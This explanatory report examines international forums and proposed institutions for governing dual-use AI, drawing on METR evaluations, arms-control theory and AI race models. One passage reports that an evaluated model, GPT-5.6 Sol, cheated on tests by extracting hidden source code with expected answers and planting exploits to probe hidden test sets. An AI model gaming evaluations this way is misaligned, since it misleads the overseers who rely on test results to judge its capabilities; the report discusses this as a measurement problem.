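# International forums for governing dual-use AI under uncertainty

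## Dual-use AI, uncertainty and the forums that exist

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence whose models, hardware or know-how serve both peaceful and military or harmful purposes. A handful of countries develop the most advanced systems, but borders do little to limit access to many AI models, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how international institutions might divide the work of governing AI. States have therefore turned to international forums, which are standing or recurring arrangements where states, sometimes joined by experts and others, exchange views or take decisions. Some are open to every member of the United Nations, and at least one has only two members. All of them face uncertainty about what future AI systems will be like, and the owners of current systems often prefer not to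 reveal them.

### One model, many uses

A microbiologist who cannot get a virus to grow in a cell culture may ask a language model what has gone wrong. Good advice can help her develop a vaccine, but it can also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen and release it. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself) may be good at finding flaws in code, which makes it useful both to engineers who repair the flaws and to intruders who exploit them. Software that recognises people in aerial images can lead a rescue crew to flood survivors or pick targets for a drone.

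Military AI and autonomous weapons overlap but are not the same thing. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. With a remotely operated drone, the operator may do all of this, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore miss much military AI, such as software that sifts intelligence, and would cover some weapons that contain no AI.

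Centrifuges and pathogens posed the dual-use problem before AI did. The same gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but an inspector can count them and take samples to check how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons need around 90 percent. A pathogen has a name and a genome, so governments can list the dangerous ones and control who may hold them.

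A general-purpose AI model has no separate military part to control. It is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) groups AI with electricity, the steam engine and the computer, technologies with so many applications that they affect almost everything. What a model does depends on the request, the tools its operator connects, any later training, and whether the safeguards are switched on. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An official who had to put GPT-5.6 Sol on a control list would first have to decide which version to classify, and two governments could honestly reach opposite answers.

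### What states do not know

Governments that meet to discuss dual-use AI are uncertain about what future systems will be able to do, what harm or benefit will follow, and what other states have and intend. These uncertainties call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

Take capability. The best-known yardstick for AI agents is METR's 50% time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Then it runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

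p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the easy mistake of reading it as the time an agent can work alone. The horizon also does not carry over directly to ordinary jobs, because the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most paid work has neither.

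In June 2026 this procedure produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

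None of the three rules is obviously right. Scoring a cheating run as a failure means assuming that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success treats breaking the test as equal to passing it. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Breaking into a test is also a skill of some interest in cyber operations, so the run that spoils the measurement may be the one an assessor of dual-use AI most wants to know about.

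METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, and it calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Assessors can therefore rule out some capabilities without a robust measurement, though in this case they relied partly on the developer's own figures.

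The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the times humans need to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. The reanalysis is one person's blog post, and it could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that might also change the doubling time.

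At one doubling every seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date at which models reach a given level by about eight months. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which depends on the scoring rule, shifts it by more than two and a half years if taken at face value.

Newer tests have not removed the difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work called for judgment: METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

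Even if everyone agreed on what a model can do, they could still disagree about its effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on real research work, the company's coding agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. How much such agents speed up research depends on which of these tasks holds researchers back, and one cannot tell that from a single score. Predicting the effects in biology or cyber operations would also require knowing who gets access and whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

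Informed people disagree widely about the risks of AI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which collected his remark and others like it, calls the prospect of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Most people who fear such extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months, and other observers contest many of the premises. Governments have tended to include both sides of the disagreement in their texts, so a state can sign them regardless of how it weighs the two. The declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, contains both "enormous global opportunities" and "serious, even catastrophic,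 harm", and Natorski finds the same pairing across many multilateral documents.

Uncertainty about rivals is different, because somebody knows the answer and may withhold much of it. For example, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how far AI was speeding up its research. They concluded that the pace of development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice that of previous years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competing developers. A government with a secret military programme has less reason to be open than Anthropic, which had let the researchers in and had something to gain from being believed.

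Intentions are even harder to determine, because the same model and chips can serve a peaceful plan or a hostile one. They can remain unclear even after a system is used in war. A News notes that, for weapons with autonomous functions, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

Better tests reduce uncertainty about capability, at least for systems that exist. Experience with systems in use, and honest reports when something goes wrong, reduce uncertainty about consequences. None of these does much to reduce uncertainty about a rival's hidden programme. That requires the rival to disclose it, or some way to check what the rival discloses. A forum that is good at science may therefore do nothing to reduce mistrust.

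### What forums can do, and who decides

A forum can assess evidence, deliberate and commit its members to action. It can assess evidence by, for example, appointing experts to weigh the existing research for governments. When it deliberates, states compare their readings of the evidence, raise their concerns and find out where they disagree. It can commit its members to action through a treaty, a voluntary pledge or an agreed procedure. The Carnegie Endowment instead divides the field by purpose: scientific understanding, common norms and standards, shared access to the benefits, and collective security. Each purpose may need all three jobs, but the jobs require different members. Assessment benefits from experts who take no instructions from governments, while a commitment to restrain the strongest systems would achieve little without the states that have them.

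People and organisations also take part in different roles, which lists of participants tend not to show. Decision-makers can vote, object or sign. Advisers supply evidence and drafts, which the decision-makers may ignore. Observers attend and may speak if the rules allow it, but cannot vote. Others are only consulted, which means they send comments before the meeting and may never learn what happened to those comments.

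Many AI forums describe themselves as "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Natorski argues that the label overstates the role of non-governmental participants, since states remain the decisive actors in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and implementing it. He draws on public documents and on his own attendance at UN and military AI meetings up to mid-2025. These sources are good evidence about formal authority but weaker evidence about influence, because a company may shape a text without having a vote if nobody else understands its model.

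In December 2026 the main forums were these:

| Forum | Who sits in it | Who decides | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The experts | The findings of a yearly report, without prescribing policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations) | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No one takes binding decisions; the co-chairs sum up | The content of a summary |
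| International AI Safety Report | About 100 researchers, with advisers from some 30 countries and several international organisations | The chair and the writers | The findings of a scientific assessment |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | The host sets the agenda; each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations and pledges |
| Network of government AI institutes | Public testing bodies of about ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union | The institutes, by agreement | Joint tests and shared methods |
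| OECD | Mostly high-income states; business, unions and civil society advise | Member states, by consensus | Recommendations without legal force |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | Member states, by majority vote | Resolutions that call for action but do not bind |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The convention's 128 states parties, with observers | States parties, by consensus | A draft instrument by 2028, and advice on whether it should bind |
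| REAIM summits on military AI | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary principles |
| United States-China AI dialogue | Officials of the two governments | Both governments together | What they discuss, and how they warn each other of incidents |

Companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models but have no formal vote in any of these forums. The bodies that assess evidence cannot require developers to provide it, and most of the others can produce only voluntary texts. The exception is the expert group on autonomous weapons, whose draft could become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief described that possibility as still open in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). However, a single state can block a decision in the group, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End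 Without Binding Agreement* points out. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has no such rule, and 163 states had called for negotiations there a month earlier.

### How one could tell whether a forum works

Two claims about forums need separate evidence. The weaker claim is that a forum improves shared understanding, so that experts from different states afterwards give closer estimates of what a model can do, or can at least identify where they disagree. The stronger claim is that a forum changes what states do, so that a government delays a deployment, admits inspectors or responds to a warning when it otherwise would not have. Theory can identify the conditions under which either should happen. Experiments and crisis exercises show how people behave, but mostly people who do not face the consequences a government would. Surveys record what experts and citizens expect or want.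 Historical cases, such as arms control and environmental treaties, involve real governments and real consequences, but they concern a different technology, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the forum. Current forums and the incidents of 2026 concern AI itself, but they cover a very short period, and a joint declaration shows only that states could agree on its wording. The weaker claim also does not imply the stronger one, because two governments may agree exactly on what a model can do and each conclude that it should build one first.

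## Theory: when rival states will share information about a dual-use technology

Rival states often arm against each other even though both would be better off if neither did. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat on any agreement, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states avoid these agreements because inspections would reveal more than whether they are complying.

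### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Their model has two states that dispute something valuable, such as influence over a region. One state, the host, could secretly develop a new weapon, and the other, the inspector, wants to prevent this. In each period the inspector either takes a costly step (an attack, sanctions, or building weapons of its own) or proposes how to divide what is in dispute. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the proposal, and then whether to invest in the weapon, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the project succeeds, the host reveals it at once to get better terms. If it fails, the inspector still detects the attempt with probability τ.

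Without a deal, the host invests in arms because a stronger host can demand a larger share. The inspector either accepts this or starts a damaging conflict. A deal spares both sides the losses from arming and conflict. The host stays unarmed, the inspector offers it better terms than it otherwise would, and the deal ends if the inspector catches the host cheating.

For a deal to last, the host must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains. This is the transparency requirement:

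δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, and S is the value the deal saves compared with its collapse. The host loses S if its project succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the project fails and the inspector notices it. W is what the host could get from a conflict once it has the weapon, and V is what it gets if the inspector punishes it.

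The inspector, for its part, must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. This is the security requirement:

1 + δA(τ) + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is the inspector's payoff from a conflict after inspections thorough enough to detect cheating with probability τ, and C is the host's payoff without a deal. The right-hand side is the total value of the dispute over all periods. The left-hand side adds the current period's value, the inspector's payoff from attacking in the next period, and the host's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the total value can keep both states in the deal.

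This example uses invented numbers. Suppose δ = 0.9, so that the dispute is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A conflict today would leave the inspector with 5 and the host with 4, and destroy the remaining 1. With the new weapon, the host could get 8. Each attempt to build it costs 0.18 and succeeds one time in five. Satellites and spies alone would detect 20 percent of attempts, which is too few to deter the host. Inspections raise that figure, but they also expose the host's defences. Every additional 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.2 from the host to the inspector in any conflict if the leak is heavy, but only 0.08 if it is light.

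| Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating, heavy leak | Value of alternatives, heavy leak | Gain from cheating, light leak | Value of alternatives, light leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 10.00 | 0.57 | 9.78 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 10.36 | 0.60 | 9.93 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 10.72 | 0.63 | 10.07 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 11.08 | 0.66 | 10.22 |

A deal is possible only if the loss is at least as large as the gain and the alternatives are worth no more than 10. With the heavy leak, inspections deter the host only if they detect at least 80 percent of attempts, but the deal is secure only if they detect no more than 40 percent, so no level of inspection meets both requirements. With the light leak, any detection rate between 57.5 and 70 percent meets both. The weapon's power and the project's chance of success are the same in both cases.

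If inspections leaked nothing, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slowly the inspector could respond. Close enough monitoring would leave the inspector no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would avoid the losses of a conflict. Fast progress in AI therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. It means the inspector needs a higher chance of detection, and whether the host can accept that much inspection depends on how much inspections leak.

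This result depends on a host being able to make detection certain by giving inspectors enough access. That is plausible for factories, since inspectors could in principle watch all of them. But a copy of an AI model may be on an undeclared computer, and access to the declared ones would not reveal it.

Coe and Vaynman also leave false alarms out of their model. They note that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because the inspector will sometimes punish an honest host. A limit on AI capabilities would be prone to false alarms. For example, under a limit of 100 hours on METR's time horizon, whether the owner of GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement would depend on the rule for scoring cheating runs. The model also assumes that only one state can arm, but this simplification matters less. The main results still hold when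 the online appendix extends the model to two arming states.

The historical evidence for the trade-off comes from three settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it continued to obstruct the inspectors. Almost all the sites it blocked were presidential palaces or belonged to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

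Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count without inspections. Late in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect a missile plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles.

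The Iraqi and British records show that governments refused inspections for fear of what they would expose, but not that a deal would otherwise have followed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but a government that had spent years trying to remove Saddam might have found other reasons to attack. They also state that these arms races make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming the trade-off caused.

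The sensor at the missile plant is the most useful precedent for AI because it reduced the amount of sensitive information revealed without making violations much harder to detect. A third party that reports only whether a state complies would do the same, provided both sides trust it. States have good reason to hesitate to trust one, because the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

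### Which technologies leak most

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the severity of the trade-off to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people produce and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and their inspections reveal more about the state's other military and civilian activities when the technology is widely used.

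Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 weapon technologies on both properties. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases:

| Technology | Prediction | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects for a deal | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s; a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Intrusive inspection of a narrow activity | 6 | Inspections of nuclear and chemical plants, but no limits on hypersonic vehicles |
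| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Limits that states check from outside or with restricted inspections | 16 | Agreements on many conventional weapons, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone" without workable deals | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons, drones or motor vehicles, and a ban on biological weapons with serious verification problems |

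Satellites entered the dead zone between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors all used them, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that cooperative monitoring might create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

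The 29 cases fit the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe graded the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. For example, relations between the superpowers also worsened while they negotiated over satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that agreements to limit military AI will fail. They argue that any sign of military use will lie deep inside the software, and that no state will let a rival examine software that may also run its other weapons and its commercial products. Flexible treaty clauses can help with uncertainty about the future, but on this view the information problem would remain even if that uncertainty were resolved. Vaynman and Volpe are extrapolating, because AI is not among their 29 cases and their rules for choosing cases exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that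 only enhance other weapons. They also treat AI as one thing, although an agreement could limit models, training runs or chips.

A finished model fits the dead zone best because it has no separate military part, and the same model may serve hospitals, banks and an army. An inspector who examined it closely enough to rule out military use might also learn enough to copy it.

A training run, the computation that produces a model, is harder to classify. Outsiders cannot tell whether a run is meant for a weapon or a chatbot. But the largest runs need enormous numbers of chips in a few places, and the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Such a computing cluster is large and slow to build, like an interwar battleship, but it has nothing like the battleship's guns to show observers what it is for.

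States could get around this by banning all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to distinguish a lorry from an army transport, but everyone would have had to do without lorries. A cap on training runs would likewise remove the need to distinguish military from civilian uses, but it would restrict both. The model does not cover agreements that restrict civilian activity to make military limits easier to check, so it cannot be used to judge when such a restriction is worthwhile.

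Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which treat the supply of advanced chips as a chokepoint, much as nuclear controls treat the material for bombs. Counting chips at the factory would show how much computing power a state is acquiring but reveal little about its armed forces. Inspecting chips where they are used would reveal far more, because companies and governments use the same chips for almost everything. Limiting how many chips a state acquires is therefore much easier than limiting how it uses them.

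The pessimistic prediction is too broad as long as the strongest AI models come from a few large clusters. A state can look for new clusters with its own satellites. If that is enough to check a limit on cluster size, no state has to admit inspectors, and detection in the model would be good enough without any leak.

Open weights undermine the monitoring of large computing clusters. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers in its file, anyone can adapt the model with far less computing power than it took to train, so there is no large cluster for states to watch. Efficiency gains undermine monitoring more slowly, by reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement halved every year, for example, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. A limit on cluster size would have to fall just as fast, and it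 would soon restrict thousands of ordinary businesses. Monitoring large clusters could therefore help states check the next generation of models, for as long as that generation needs such clusters, but it can't control capabilities that have already spread.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Inspections check whether states are keeping their commitments. States that have made no commitments may still learn how far their rivals have advanced in developing a technology, but it is not obvious that this makes anyone safer.

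*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

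Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because when capabilities differ widely, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

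A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when both capabilities are public.

The order can change when there is less enmity. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50 percent when the teams know nothing, 78 percent when each knows only about itself, and 67 percent when they also know about each other. The paper's abstract gives the simpler claim that the danger increases the more the teams know, and Armstrong and colleagues describe the exception later. The exception matters for any forum that would publish capabilities, because states already know something about their own.

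In this model the better score always wins. Research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

P = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as m grows the race approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 98 percent chance at m = 20.

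When capabilities become public, two states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and give up safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, the first effect is stronger, so publishing capabilities reduces the risk. The race in their model also becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, because each state then relies partly on the other to be cautious.

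It is unclear which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is another version of an existing one, and low decisiveness where researchers must search widely for something that works. AI developers train larger versions of existing models, which suggests that a lead in chips and skill matters a lot, but they also look for new methods, which a laggard might find first. Enmity is at least as hard to measure as decisiveness.

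These models leave out the most common argument for openness, which is that disclosure can correct an exaggerated fear of a rival. In both models, the states already know the correct range of possible capabilities, so they have no such fear to correct. Exaggerated fears have driven real races. Albert Einstein, for example, said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, agree that a race might be especially intense if rivals overestimate each other, but they doubt that more disclosure would make overestimates less likely.

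More generally, a model without data can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe AI. Both race models assume that the race has a finish line, that each competitor calculates as one person would, and that every gain in safety reduces performance by an equal amount. The last assumption is already doubtful. Guest and Williams point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers, can make it both safer and more useful. A developer would adopt such a method even during a race. Laboratory games in which players must stay below an uncertain danger threshold can test how people respond to risk, but they cannot supply the value of m for AI either.

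Publishing a ranking of national capabilities could calm a race or inflame it, so a forum should not assume either effect. Secrecy about capabilities is easiest to defend when rivals are hostile and closely matched, and a small lead would decide the outcome, but that is also when governments will most want to know where they stand.

### What a forum can put on its agenda

Guest and Williams looked for topics that American and Chinese experts could discuss at unofficial meetings without causing two kinds of harm. The first is proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how strong a country's systems are when that country's government did not want this known. They consider national security a firmer reason to avoid unintended disclosure than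 its effect on races, because the race models give conflicting predictions about that effect.

The assessments of governance practices, safety methods and training methods in the following table draw on Guest and Williams. The assessments of test results and inspections apply the race models and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

| Topic | What a rival could learn | How a forum could treat it |
|---|---|---|
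| Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and national rules | Little, if speakers leave out technical details that are not public | Discuss openly |
| Safety methods that add little capability, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Ways to make a system safer | Discuss in technical detail |
| How to test whether a model could evade human oversight | The test method, but not necessarily any model's score | Discuss the method and leave out results |
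| Training methods that make models easier to steer | How to build a more useful model, including for military purposes | Keep to published work |
| Scores of unreleased models on dangerous tasks | How close the rivals are | Share only on terms agreed beforehand |
| Inspection of a computing cluster | Whether the owner complies, and what else runs there | Negotiate access in detail |

The sorting is the judgment of two researchers, and nobody has tested it against what leaks from real meetings. It covers only what participants put on the agenda, so it leaves out risks such as a spy befriending a delegate over dinner. The categories can also shift, because work that begins as safety research can turn out to improve capabilities. Guest and Williams give the example of research into the inner workings of models, which seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

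The easiest information to share may also be the least valuable. Hatz summarises Ding's (2024) study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, in which sharing complex safety technologies required close technical work and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rivals in a forum can exchange a checklist at their first meeting, but they would probably need years of contact before sharing the design of a control system.

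Safety knowledge can also change how states behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of risky technology races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Hatz points to the same work's result that safety investments can increase overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. A forum that shares a safety method should therefore also consider whether its members will use it to reduce the danger or to move faster at the same level of danger.

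*The IAEA Solution*, another 2022 model, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer. But when technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits. For AI, the leader would need discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but do not help it build the technology it has given up. These may be hard to find because AI is a general-purpose technology.

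States that need to exchange information about capabilities could limit how much they reveal. The sensor at the missile plant revealed one fact about each missile and hid the rest. A trusted tester could likewise report only whether a model exceeds an agreed threshold, and keep the model's score and weights secret. This would reduce the information leak in Coe and Vaynman's model, but not necessarily the danger in the race models, because two states that both exceed a high threshold would learn that they are close in capability.

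Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states whose technology falls in the dead zone should try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Rivals might agree not to use AI agents against each other's power grids without agreeing on which agents each may own. Neither side would have to open its laboratories to inspection, since a victim would notice the effects of an attack, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for an attack that shuts down a port for a day, but it would be a poor way to prevent a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

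## Proposed institutions for joint assessment and joint action

Most proposals for new AI institutions are modelled on an existing one, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, collected 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by the job each institution would do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that might need international work, from safety research to control over chips, and grouped them into four bodies. Four of the eleven researchers who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee.

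The following table uses the seven models and draws on both works. The column on information follows from how the existing bodies operate.

| Model | Members | Powers | Source of its information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus (climate panel) | Experts, often nominated by states | Publishes findings | Published research and what companies disclose | Little settled science and poor access to data |
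| Political forum (G7, G20) | States | Voluntary norms; prepares negotiations | Members' own statements | Broad groups agree on little, and nothing binds |
| Coordination of rules (civil aviation body) | States and their regulators | Sets standards, helps countries adopt them, may certify them | Reports and reviews of national regulators | Standards go out of date quickly |
| Enforcement (nuclear and chemical inspectorates) | Parties to a treaty | Inspections, licences, bans, export controls | Declarations and inspections | States resist the access it needs |
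| Emergency response (World Health Organization alerts) | States and regulators | Warns and coordinates | Notices from the state where the event occurs | Acts once the danger is already loose |
| Joint research (CERN) | Participating states, perhaps companies | Runs its own projects | Its own experiments and any models companies share | May leak models or drain talent from companies |
| Sharing of benefits (Gavi, the vaccine alliance) | Donors, recipients and companies | Grants access, sometimes with conditions | Suppliers and recipients | May spread dangerous technology |

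One institution can do several of these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could likewise reward states for accepting controls. However, none of the four bodies they describe is an emergency service, and the Institute for Law & AI found few proposals for one.

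### An expert panel

An expert panel is the easiest of these bodies to set up, because states give up almost nothing by supporting it. Ho and colleagues propose an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, whose experts would assess the evidence and inform policy without prescribing it. The UN has since appointed a panel with a similar task.

Such a panel would have far less research to assess than the climate panel it is modeled on. The climate assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Roberts points out in the Institute for Law & AI's review that the climate panel also followed almost two decades of international assessments. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and companies still own much of the best evidence. Unlike climate scientists, who can measure carbon dioxide without a company's permission, researchers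 need the developer's consent to study an unreleased AI model.

Two suggestions in the review would help a little. Kemp and colleagues wanted a full assessment every three years and quick reports on urgent questions in between. Bak-Coleman and colleagues hoped that a panel would have enough standing to persuade companies to share data, but Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed that persuasion has limits.

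A panel must also choose between expertise and representation. Including members from every region makes it more legitimate, but governments may nominate people who will defend the national position. The study of AI risk is less able to resist such pressure than climate science was, because it is not an established discipline. Ho and colleagues conclude that a broadly representative commission might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels may suit a field that changes quickly.

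### An agency with inspectors

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" covers several possible agencies that differ in how closely they would monitor states. In the mildest version, states would report on their own compliance, for example by registering large training runs. A stricter agency would review whether each country has adopted good rules and enforces them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The strictest would send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security implies the same.

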